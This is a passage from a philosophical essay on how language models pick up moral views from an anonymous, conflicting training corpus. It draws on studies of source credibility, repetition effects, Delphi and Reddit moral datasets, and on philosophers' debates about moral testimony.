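Developers could make this easier by telling the model where each document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a page's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the last 10%, so that the model can also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on average as an ordinary model, with 33% less training text. After training, putting a suitable address in front of a question could also steer the model's style of answer.

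The experiment most relevant to anonymity replaced the addresses with meaningless codes. This experiment and another with machine-generated topic labels indicated that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The model can use this grouping without recognising the source's name. That would let it connect a forum's claims about care homes with the same forum's other claims, which a reader of unlabelled text usually cannot do. The code would give the forum a track record in Matheson's sense without revealing anything else about it.

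Other labels are judgements about the document. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with topic labels and with a quality score from 0 to 5, assigned by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of how educational 450,000 web pages were. Of the three, addresses made the models' predictions improve fastest during training. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a model whose developers put each document's source, subject area, release date and credibility in front of its text.

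Dates would help with moral text because a model could tell an 1850 editorial from a 2020 one. Credibility labels are harder to assign. A developer can rate a medical page by checking the doses on it, but rating a page of moral verdicts requires deciding which verdicts are right. Labelling a bishop's sermons credible and a blogger's replies doubtful, or the reverse, would settle part of the dispute before training began.

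### Repetition against credibility

Researchers can give a trained model contradictory documents and see which it follows. This tests how the model uses text in its prompt, which may differ from how it learns from a corpus. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about people, buildings and organisations, with each fact attributed to a source. The subjects and sources were all invented, so the models could not rely on facts they already knew.

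All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. When both facts had a source, nearly all the models ranked the types of source in much the same order, with government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The sources were unknown and had no track records, so the models were presumably applying general associations from training.

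Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues compared a government agency with a social media user, then showed the user's version twice. Every model switched to the user's version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points, although both copies came from the same user. Two users who each stated the fact in a separate table produced a shift of about 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models stayed with the government's version. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people supported it.

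This is backwards on any of the accounts of agreement discussed earlier, because another witness can add evidence that another copy cannot. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79%.

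Models also differ in how closely they follow a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and described the hint's source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model followed the hint in 1.3% of cases when the stated reliability was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. For a Claude model the rates were 2.6% and 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's rate changed comparatively little. These results show that models with similar training can treat the same information about a source quite differently. They don't show that any model deferred too much, since it can be sensible to follow a source that is right 90% of the time.

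*The SMeL Test* (2025) gives models contradictory answers from a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source, and none of the models it tested consistently believed the trustworthy one. Some were influenced by the order of the sources, though order is surely not a reason to believe either one. Llama models favoured the first source by a wide margin, while GPT-4o often favoured the last. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

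### Models trained on a crowd's verdicts

A more direct way to give a model moral views is to train it on moral verdicts alone. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The journal version is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations from four existing datasets. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and most of them were educated white Americans.

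Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgement on 92.8% of situations it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples and 60.2% for GPT-3. It could often adjust to context, judging it wrong to kill a bear, okay to kill a bear to save a child, and wrong to kill a bear to please a child. It reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements, so the underlying model must already have learned much of what Delphi needed from ordinary text.

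The 92.8% measures agreement with the crowd, and Jiang and colleagues do not endorse the crowd's judgements as correct. If most of the workers were wrong about something, a perfect score would require Delphi to be wrong too. Some of Delphi's answers reflected the crowd's limits. It called eating with the left hand normal even in India, where many people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that people of various groups have a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall and with about 6% of those about people's economic position.

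Delphi's error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements were changed to say that people *should* have these rights. Perhaps Delphi had learned that the world treats poor people unfairly and took the original wording as a description of how things are. If so, it was partly right about the facts and largely right about the morality. The same ambiguity affects a training corpus, where "women cannot vote" may be a complaint in one document and a rule in another.

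The crowd was also less varied than the figure of 1.7 million judgements suggests. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the first version, pointed out that all of its datasets came partly or wholly from Reddit. Three of them relied heavily on one forum, r/AmItheAsshole, which also supplied the quarrels in the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. One of the datasets, *Moral Stories*, took its material from another, *Social Chemistry*, which supplied about 1.5 million of Delphi's 1.7 million judgements. The journal version no longer lists *Scruples*, the dataset most directly based on the forum, but a large part of Delphi's training data still came from the sort of situation that Reddit users choose to write about.

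The same forum has become a standard place to compare models with people. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a collection of over seven million verdicts taken from 15 million comments. Users post under pseudonyms and can usually read each other's verdicts before writing their own, so the collection provides much less evidence than the same number of independent verdicts would. The paper also describes *Scruples*, a dataset of 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgements, which showed that people often disagree about such questions. It mentions research from 2022 in which men and older people were more likely to receive negative verdicts. They may have behaved worse, or users may have judged them more harshly, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

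Many comparisons record only the most popular verdict on each post. Suppose that 60% of commenters blame a woman for skipping her sister's wedding and 40% don't. A model that always blames her matches the popular verdict every time, while a model that blames her 60% of the time matches it only 60% of the time, although it represents the commenters much better. To avoid this problem, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) kept every individual judgement on 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and gave each post a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for full agreement.

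Researchers also try to test models on posts that were not in their training data. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used posts written after the models' training data ended, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce the overlap with known training data. A model might agree with the forum on an old quarrel only because it remembers the thread, so agreement on a new one is better evidence that it has learned something about how such people judge.

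### What models do with a contested question

A model could respond to a disputed moral question by always giving the same verdict, by varying its verdict each time in proportion to opinion, or by declining to choose. Pretraining alone would tend to produce varying verdicts. Training on people's ratings pushes models towards one consistent kind of answer, and developers also train their chatbots to be even-handed on some public controversies. A chatbot asked whether abortion is wrong will usually set out the main arguments without taking a side. Asked about a private quarrel like those on Reddit, it will often say who was to blame.

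Matheson's argument recommends declining to choose when speakers conflict and the hearer cannot assess them. But a chatbot may decline because of its developer's policy, not because it weighed the testimony and found it inconclusive. A conflict about which no developer has a policy is a better test. Schuster and colleagues provided one by adding the option "Can't be answered" to questions about their invented facts. When the facts came without sources, nothing favoured either side, so this was the only reasonable answer. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than half. Adding the names of the sources made only a small difference for most models.

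The conflicts were factual, and some newer or larger models may abstain more often, but most of the models tested picked a side when they had no reason to. On moral dilemmas, as the robbery and the reordered rankings showed, a model's choice can also depend on a word like "not" or on which option comes first. That kind of variation does not represent a divided public. If 60% of people would let the repairman rob the store, a model that reproduced their spread would approve about 60% of the time, however the question was asked.

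It is therefore hard to say whose views a model's answers resemble on a contested question without specifying the wording and the subject. The answer is fairly clear for Delphi, because its developers know who the crowdworkers were and acknowledge that it fits the views of some Americans better than those of people in many non-English-speaking countries. A commercial chatbot draws on the public web, the preferences of raters whose identities the company rarely discloses, and the company's own rules. A user who sees it condemn a practice has little chance of finding out which of these sources led it to do so.

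### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers have trained models only on text written before a certain year, which is close to the thought experiment of a model in 1700. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese texts up to 1840. Its developers warn that it repeats the attitudes of those texts, and that modern readers will find some of its output about women, ethnic groups and social rank offensive. They present this as a caution to users, not a measurement, but one would expect it from a model that predicts its sources.

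*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, an English-language model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. To check that modern knowledge had not leaked in, its developers used descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models predicted the descriptions of later events less well than those of earlier ones, while a modern model predicted both about equally well. This confirms that the historical models do not know about events after their cut-off. The test does not measure their moral views, though a model that has never read about the two world wars or the end of colonial empires is unlikely to share modern opinions about war and empire.

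The TypewriterLM team also had to keep modern opinions out of the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by giving it examples, which today often come from another model. Those examples would have passed on modern views, so the team took the answers directly from historical documents. Their precaution shows how much of a chatbot's outlook can come from this later training.

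Modern models are trained on plenty of old books, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that leading models did not write convincingly when told to write as if they lived in an earlier period. Fine-tuning a model on period text worked better, but human readers could still tell its writing from genuine period text. The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books published between 1880 and 1914. They concluded that this was the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, though it made the writing somewhat less fluent.

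A model's views depend heavily on when its sources lived, and telling it to write as someone from another period only partly changes those views. A model trained on text from 1840 may not condemn slavery as a modern model does. Both learn by predicting the next word, so the difference comes from their corpora.

### What source-weighting could track in moral writing

The tag experiment shows that training can check an anonymous source in something like the way a reductionist would. The model learned that statements with one tag had fitted the rest of its evidence, and because of that track record it later gave more weight to new statements with the same tag. But if a model gives weight to a source only because it looks official, it is relying on something a reductionist would want to check.

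We can test whether this weighting works on factual matters because we know the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues knew who Cleopatra was, so they could measure whether the model absorbed more truth from text with the reliable tag. A strict reductionist would object that the other documents in the corpus are only more testimony, so nobody has checked the claims against anything outside it. But many of the people who wrote about ports, medicines and queens had looked at the ports, tested the medicines or read the surviving records. Agreement with their documents is therefore a decent guide to the facts, and a model that favours sources with a record of such agreement will usually favour accurate ones.

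The other documents that bear on a moral verdict are mostly other people's moral verdicts. Suppose a model had learned from everything printed in Pennsylvania in 1737, with each author's works under a separate tag. Benjamin Lay's attacks on slaveholding Quakers would have been a poor guide to what most other authors thought, so training would have taught the model to learn less from his next book than from a pamphleteer who repeated what his neighbours already believed. This is worse than counting Lay as one voice among many, because his dissent on slavery would also reduce the weight given to his opposition to cruelty to animals. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a related danger, that models could come to trust common misunderstandings or dominant biases because so much other text seems to support them.

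The weighting might still track something better than popularity. A writer who gets facts right, applies the same principles throughout and describes a care home in details only a visitor would know is probably a somewhat better judge of care homes than one who does none of these things. These qualities leave traces in text that could help a model predict other text, so training might reward attention to them. But an official tone or repetition may count for more. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions tend to reproduce the power relations of their societies, and that people at the margins can sometimes be more credible about them. A model that ranked a workhouse's annual report above an inmate's letter would often get the dates right but miss what was wrong with the workhouse.

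An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could first train a model on factual claims only, with one tag for accurate sources and another for inaccurate ones. In a second round, both kinds of source would give verdicts on invented practices, such as a village's custom for dividing a dead woman's goods. If the model later endorsed the accurate sources' verdicts more often, it would be using factual accuracy as a guide to moral reliability. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

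A positive result would show how models learn, but not whether they should learn that way. That depends on how strongly factual and moral reliability are correlated in real writers, which nobody can yet measure, as the example of the medical sites showed.

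## How a pessimist about moral testimony should judge the corpus

Even if training taught a model to give the most weight to the best moral judges in its corpus, many pessimists about moral testimony would still object to how it got its moral views. They would also object to a person who settled moral questions by taking the word of one wise and honest friend, so their objection doesn't depend on the advice being bad. Whether relying on a corpus is any worse depends on what they think is wrong with relying on the friend.

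Robert Hopkins divides pessimists into two camps. Unavailability pessimists think that a hearer never gets moral knowledge from testimony. Unusability pessimists think that she can get it, but that some further norm forbids her to rely on it. Suppose a friend with excellent moral judgment tells you that you ought to report a surgeon who has been drinking at work. An unavailability pessimist thinks her word doesn't give you knowledge that you ought to. An unusability pessimist thinks you may well know it now, but that you shouldn't settle the question by taking her word for it.

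Hopkins considers unusability the stronger position. He examines five unavailability accounts, rejects them all, and argues that any other would fail too. He suggests a norm that we must grasp for ourselves the moral reasons behind a moral view. Taking someone's word can't give us that grasp, whichever theory of testimony is correct. He leaves open whether this kind of pessimism is true.

This division suggests a simple but only partly right answer about the corpus. The corpus's writers are mostly unknown, they contradict each other, and training blends their verdicts together. On this answer, these facts should matter a lot to unavailability pessimists, since they make it harder to learn anything from the corpus, and very little to unusability pessimists, who would object to relying on the friend as well.

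### Pessimists who think others cannot give us moral knowledge

Hills considers several reasons for thinking that testimony cannot supply moral knowledge. One is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which you can't pick up from a description. She accepts that being kind without being patronising takes skill, but argues that "you ought to be kind" is an ordinary proposition that someone could tell you. Another reason is that you can't properly understand a moral claim, and so can't know it, without access to the reasons it is true. She replies that people can understand "that remark was unkind" without knowing what made it unkind.

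If either argument worked, a corpus would be no worse than the friend, because someone who can't get moral knowledge from anybody loses nothing when the speakers are anonymous or disagree. The strictest unavailability pessimists therefore have no special objection to a corpus.

The simple answer fits a weaker view much better. On this view, people could in principle give us moral knowledge, but reliable advisers are too hard to find. McGrath's argument that nobody can calibrate moral judges supports this view, and so does the argument from disagreement that Hopkins discusses. Hills replies that you need only someone with the right experience and good judgement about the question at hand. In the case of the drinking surgeon, that might be a retired ward sister who once had to report a colleague. But a reader of unsigned posts may have no way to tell which ones the ward sister wrote. Disagreement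 makes the search harder, since the reader knows that some of the writers must be wrong. Counting verdicts might help, but only if the writers judge better than chance and fairly independently.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, argues that the shortage of identifiable advisers can't be the whole problem. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as Google Maps gives directions. He thinks something would be wrong with people who simply deferred to it, even if we knew it was reliable. He also imagines a man who has lost his memory and discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong. The man knows whose opinion it was and has no reason to suspect a trick, yet readopting it on that basis seems problematic. By contrast, if he discovered that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably just believe it.

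Howell also doubts that disagreement explains the problem with moral deference. Someone who has never heard of a moral controversy and has an expert at hand still seems to be doing something odd if she defers. And hardly anyone disagrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, but deferring about that seems even worse than deferring about a controversial question.

Default trust gives a model its best warrant for claims that nearly all the writers in a corpus accept, but pessimists like Howell find deference on these claims the most disturbing. A person who needs to be told that torture is wrong must lack the feelings that would have made it obvious. It is less clear that this counts against a model, since a model starts pretraining ignorant of everything, including what torture is.

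### Three accounts of what is wrong with relying on the friend

Hills thinks that people who rely on pure moral testimony miss out on moral understanding, which is understanding why a moral claim is true. She describes it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, and she can do both in similar cases.

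For example, suppose you understand why it is wrong to move your mother into a care home against her will. You can explain that she is able to make her own decisions and that this one is about her own life. You can work out that the same reason counts against selling her car without asking her, and that it may no longer apply if she develops severe dementia. If you had only taken a friend's word for it, you might not be able to do any of this.

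Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters. It helps you judge correctly in new circumstances, and it allows your right actions to be morally worthy, meaning that you do them for the reasons that make them right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him to may mean well and does the right thing, but on Hills's account his action isn't morally worthy. Still, she thinks some people's judgement is poor enough that they would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, though this falls short of the ideal.

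Howell thinks the deferring person's problem is not quite a lack of understanding. He describes Urkel, who has a deep knowledge of ethical theory but no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. With the answers, he can explain and justify any further verdict at length. Ursula can't follow sophisticated explanations and is bad at giving reasons, but she reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it. Urkel has the understanding that Hills describes, but Ursula, who lacks it, seems in some ways the better moral agent.

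Howell concludes that the trouble lies in how a belief relates to the rest of the person. A virtue such as generosity consists of reliable dispositions to act, feel and believe in certain ways, each supporting the others. Someone who believes that she ought to give money to the poor only because an app told her so may feel no urge to give any, and may not notice that the belief conflicts with others she holds. Howell thinks she is less good as a person than someone whose belief came from her own character, but he doesn't think she is wrong to defer, and deferring may often be the best thing she can do.

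Hills replies that a belief can be isolated wherever it came from. Someone might just see that stem cell research is all right without connecting this to anything else she thinks. A belief taken on trust might fit well with a person's other views, or be the first step towards an integrated set of views.

Fileva's objection to both accounts is that we let people rely on their own judgement even when they lack understanding or feeling. Most philosophers trust their intuitions about whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, though they find it very hard to say what the intuitions are tracking. A person can also judge that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without feeling distressed. We accept such judgements because the person made them herself, and we object when she leaves the work to other people.

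Fileva explains the objection by what she calls collective moral governance. In most Western societies, she says, people assume that every adult without a serious cognitive impairment can judge moral questions and has a duty to do so, much as citizens should take part in politics. The community is more likely to find the truth if it consults everyone's "moral compass", which includes people's intuitions as well as their arguments. Physics, by contrast, we leave to physicists. Moral deference is therefore "guilty until proven innocent", though a good reason, such as very high stakes, can justify it. She accepts that other societies have different practices, such as religious communities that expect believers to consult a holy book or a religious authority instead.

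### Which complaints a corpus makes worse

On Hills's account, the writers' anonymity doesn't matter, because an unsigned explanation can be as good as a signed one. Disagreement doesn't do much harm either, since a reader who sees people argue may learn which considerations matter and why. Combining verdicts is more of a problem. In the earlier example of three people who wrote about eating meat, Ben and Cara both denied that killing animals for food is wrong, but each rejected the other's reason. A learner who adopts the majority verdict therefore accepts a conclusion for which no explanation has majority support.

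Anonymity matters slightly more to Howell. He thinks it is less troubling to ask a priest to apply values you already share with him than to ask him what to value. Someone who reads an anonymous verdict usually can't tell what values it came from, so she can't restrict herself to advisers who share hers. A model starts pretraining with no values to share with an adviser, so all of its early moral learning is what Howell calls foundational deference, the kind he finds most troubling.

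Aggregation and conflict make the problem Howell describes much worse. One person's verdicts usually come from one character, and even a flawed character tends to have some unity. A learner who takes a view about debt from a banker, about loyalty from a soldier and about forgiveness from a nun may end up with beliefs that don't support each other. Howell says such people are hard to trust because it is difficult to predict how they will act and whom they will praise or blame. The models whose verdicts on the robbery depended on the word "not" seem similarly unpredictable, although contradictions in their sources may not have caused this.

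On the other hand, Howell points out that we raise children less by telling them what is right than by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, hoping that they will acquire the right drives and feelings. Pretraining also shapes dispositions instead of adding statements to a list. A moral view that a model picked up from thousands of stories, quarrels and court cases may be connected to much else it learned, so it could be less isolated than an answer from an app. But virtue on Howell's account also requires appropriate feelings, and nobody knows whether a model has any.

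Fileva's account gives the most surprising result, because aggregation could weaken her objection. A person who relies on one friend consults one moral compass besides her own, whereas a corpus contains the results of millions. We should expect conflict when a community consults everybody. Fileva notes that dissenters can do important moral work, because someone who speaks out to her own detriment gives the rest of us evidence that we may be doing wrong. Benjamin Lay did this for the Quakers. A learner that keeps only the majority's verdict discards that evidence.

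Two things limit this advantage. A corpus leaves out the many people who never wrote anything, and it contains far fewer independent judgements than writers because many writers were repeating someone else. A model that only reproduces the verdicts adds no judgement of its own, and if its output ends up on web pages, the next model may be trained on it as if it were further agreement. Whether a model has any duty to contribute a judgement is a separate question, since Fileva derives the duty from what we expect of adult members of a community.

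| Complaint | Does anonymity make it worse? | Does aggregation? | Does conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can pass on moral knowledge | No. A friend you know well can't either | No. Adding more speakers who can't pass it on doesn't help or hurt | No. There was no knowledge to lose |
| Reliable advisers are too hard to find | Yes. A reader can't check a writer's experience or record | Perhaps the reverse, if writers are independent and better than chance | Yes. Some of the possible advisers must be wrong |
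| The learner doesn't understand why the verdict is true | No. An unsigned explanation can be as good as a signed one | Yes. Members of a majority may have incompatible reasons | No. Objections can show which reasons matter |
| The belief is isolated from the learner's character | Slightly. A reader can't choose writers who share her values | Yes. The verdicts come from many different outlooks | Yes. Some of them pull against each other |
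| The learner leaves moral thinking to others | Slightly. It is harder to tell whose judgement is missing | Perhaps the reverse, if many writers judged for themselves | No, provided the learner pays attention to dissenters |

So the simple answer works best for anonymity, which matters a great deal only to people who think good advisers are hard to find. It fails for aggregation, because Hills and Howell can raise an objection there that they could not raise against the friend.

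### Arguments in the corpus

These complaints are about bare verdicts, but a corpus contains much more. The forum user who thought it wrong to put your mother in a home "because she would never have done it to you" gave a reason. Judges explain their decisions, and dissenting judges explain what they think the majority got wrong. Philosophers publish objections and replies. A daughter's account of her father's first month in a care home may change a reader's mind without containing any verdict. A learner that used all this would not need to take anyone's word about care homes.

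Such a learner would no longer be relying on testimony in the way pessimists criticise. Fileva observes that someone who sufficiently understands why a moral claim is true doesn't believe it on another person's say-so, even if that person got her to understand it. If her adviser later changed his mind, that might not give her enough reason to change hers. Howell similarly counts a belief as deferential only if another person's opinion sustains it, whether or not that opinion first prompted it.

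For a model to use the reasons in this way, its verdicts would have to depend on them. Suppose researchers trained a model on documents about an invented village where only the eldest child inherits the family's well. Many documents call the custom wrong, and some explain that it forces the younger children to walk five miles for water. The researchers then tell the model that the village has laid pipes to every house. A model that used the reason should become less critical of the custom, while one that had learned only the verdict should keep condemning it. The researchers could also vary how many documents contain the bare verdict while keeping the explanation the same. If the model's view followed the number of verdicts, it would be relying on what people said about the custom rather than on what was wrong with it.

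A model would also have to distinguish good arguments from common ones. Pretraining rewards it equally for predicting the next sentence of a good argument or a bad one, and a corpus contains plenty of fluent arguments for slavery. A model might learn that people follow "slavery is permissible" with "because the Bible allows it" in the same way that it learns the verdict. It could then state reasons without holding them as its own. Checking that the premises support the conclusion would help a little, but it can't show whether the premises are true.

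Even a model that reasoned well would have to take its moral premises from the corpus. To conclude from facts about pigs that factory farming is wrong, it must already accept something like the claim that causing needless pain is bad. It would resemble Urkel, with the corpus in place of the app. Howell admits that everyone runs out of reasons eventually, but at that point other people have intuitions, while Urkel has only what someone told him. The reply from arguments therefore answers Hills better than it answers Howell. Reasoning this way would still greatly reduce how much the model takes on trust, because it could reach its contested verdicts from a few premises that hardly anyone disputes. It would also avoid the problem Pettit saw in changing one belief to match a majority while keeping the beliefs that support its opposite.

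Most published tests of language models' moral competence can't show whether the models use reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on moral questions. All but one tested the models' verdicts. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether a model's justification was the basis for its verdict.

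Snoswell and colleagues also found that 52 of the papers compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, often the verdicts of crowdworkers or experts. Such tests can't distinguish a model that has learned the crowd's reasons from one that has learned only its verdicts, since both would score well. By their assessment, all but one of the papers also gave models descriptions that already picked out the morally relevant facts, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. On Hills's account, understanding includes seeing which facts are reasons, so supplying those facts leaves much of that ability untested.

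This was a survey, so it doesn't show that models fail to use reasons. Nearly half of the papers date from 2024, and researchers may have filled the gap since mid-2025. But the results of individual experiments are not encouraging. In the study by Elkins and Chun, a model sometimes gave an explanation that contradicted its decision and so can hardly have been the reason for it.

### Using the corpus as a check

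A pessimist could also allow you to use the corpus as a check on your own judgment. Suppose you have thought hard about whether to report the surgeon and decided against it, and then learn that most people who have faced the same choice disagree. You might become less sure of your decision without adopting their view.

Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, argues against moral self-sufficiency, the view that only your own reasoning should determine your moral judgements and how confident you are in them. In his dissertation, *An Ethics of Uncertainty* (2011), he distinguishes two versions. Moral isolationism says that you should ignore other people's moral testimony. Moral self-containment says that their disagreement may prompt you to think again, but that you may then disregard it. Nguyen rejects both because we check laboratory results, sums and old memories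 against other people's, and he sees no good reason to treat moral judgement differently. If a thoughtful and decent person still disagrees after you have reviewed your arguments, that gives you some reason to doubt yourself, even if you can't see what she has noticed.

Nguyen grants that something is wrong with complete moral obedience, in which a person stops taking part in moral thinking. But he thinks that checking your judgement against other people's is nearly the opposite, because it means trying harder to get it right.

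Lee, Robson and Sinclair's *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence* makes a similar distinction. In its first-order role, testimony gives you a basis for a new judgement. In its higher-order role, it is evidence about whether you responded properly to the evidence you already had, so it can lead you to lower your confidence or suspend judgement. Lee and colleagues argue that the usual reasons for pessimism apply only to the first-order role. If testimony moves you from thinking that eating meat is wrong to being unsure, you haven't acquired a new moral judgement that lacks understanding or feeling. Pessimists concerned with autonomy have a better case for rejecting both roles, but they point out that paying attention to signs that your judgement has gone wrong could itself be an exercise of autonomy.

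Anonymity matters more in this role than the general complaints would suggest. Nguyen says that disagreement counts most when it comes from especially trustworthy people. Lee and colleagues tentatively add another condition, which they illustrate with Sally the saint and Bertie the bastard, who are equally reliable judges and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally doesn't eat it. Bertie eats nothing but steak, invests his spare money in factory farms, and says that he doesn't care about morality. Lee and colleagues think that Sally's word should make us doubt ourselves more than Bertie's, though they report that one reader of the paper didn't share this intuition. If they are right, the reader of an anonymous post against eating meat lacks a relevant fact, because she can't tell whether its writer eats meat.

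A harder problem arises when the learner is a model. Lee and colleagues' cases all begin with someone who has already formed her own judgement, and a new model has none. Its later moral views come from the text it would check them against. Lee and colleagues accept that testimony has no higher-order role if it isn't independent of testimony the hearer has already considered. Wittgenstein described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. A model that compares its view of eating meat with the views in its corpus is doing something similar.

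The comparison is sometimes more informative than that. If a model reasons from widely accepted premises about pain to the conclusion that factory farming is wrong, and finds that most writers about farming disagree, then either something in the corpus is mistaken or its own reasoning is, and either is worth knowing. But this check can reveal only inconsistency, so it would miss an error that runs through both the premises and the verdicts, as support for slavery did in much of what people wrote before 1700.

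People whose writing is not in the corpus would provide a better check. Researchers could interview care home residents who have never written anything online and compare their answers with the model's. The residents' views wouldn't be wholly independent of the corpus, since they have read some of the same newspapers, but they know things that few of its writers knew. The model could then use their testimony as Nguyen recommends, as a reason for doubt and not as an instruction.

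### Whether optimists need an adviser they can identify

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. People ask each other for moral advice all the time, and much of the advice is good. On Hills's summary, Sliwa thinks the cases philosophers use to make deference look odd are odd for other reasons. Sometimes the person asking doesn't know something basic, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people. Her ignorance is disturbing, but there is nothing wrong with asking. In other cases the question is controversial, and we shouldn't expect to find a reliable adviser on any controversial question, moral or not. In others, the person seems to be asking only to avoid responsibility.

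This defence suits a model quite well on basic moral claims. A model that learns from other people that murder is wrong remedies an ignorance it could not have avoided. The defence also agrees with the earlier conclusion that a model can't simply take anyone's word about eating meat. Fileva objects that Sliwa seems to leave few cases of acceptable deference, since Sliwa finds fault with asking about easy questions and about disputed ones. But many questions are neither easy nor disputed. After a quarrel, for example, you may be too angry to judge whether you owe your brother an apology, although anyone else could see that you do.

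In that example it matters who the adviser is, because you would ask someone who knows you both and has no stake in the quarrel. No writer in a corpus fits that description. But from thousands of accounts of family quarrels, a learner could still pick up the more general lesson that insulting someone's child usually calls for an apology, even if the parent started the argument. It wouldn't need to know who wrote the accounts, because hardly anyone disagrees with it.

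David Enoch defends deference by appealing to risk. As Fileva reports his argument, when the stakes are high, as when we judge whether a war is just, the reasons to get the answer right may outweigh any reasons against deferring. Suppose you judge such questions correctly 70% of the time and your friend does so 85% of the time. If you act on her judgement when you disagree, you cut your risk of doing wrong from 30% to 15%. A pessimist who insists that you rely on your own judgement asks other people to bear the extra risk, such as people living in the areas that will be bombed.

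This argument doesn't require you to know your adviser's name. Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) illustrate this in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* with the story of Gillian, whose ship runs aground on an island where the inhabitants are at war. She has to make urgent moral decisions and knows that she isn't good at them. She can take one of two e-readers, each containing a different expert's moral beliefs, and it will show her the relevant belief. They define a moral expert as someone whose moral beliefs are significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. Gillian has no reason to prefer one expert to the other, and Reisner and Van Weelden conclude that expert testimony is in an important sense impersonal.

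But Gillian knows that the beliefs on the e-readers belong to experts, and a corpus comes with no such guarantee. Without that knowledge, she would have two lists of opinions and no reason to follow either. The risk argument requires evidence that a source is more reliable than the alternative, and knowing an adviser's identity is one way to get it. Jones's Peter could get such evidence about the women around him if some of the sexism they noticed before he did later became obvious to him.

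You can compare your friend's judgement with your own, but a new model has no judgement of its own to compare with the writers'. If someone asks whether a war is just, it can set out the arguments and decline to choose, which carries little risk of endorsing a wrong answer. Enoch's argument is stronger when a model has to act. Suppose a model that manages someone's email finds a message a stranger sent by mistake, describing her medical history. It must do something with the message, and if it has learned from the corpus that people shouldn't pass on strangers' secrets, it will probably act better than if it had no moral view at all. It doesn't need to know who the writers were, because nearly all of them would say the same. Where they are divided, following the larger group may still reduce a model's risk of acting wrongly, but nobody can say by how much.
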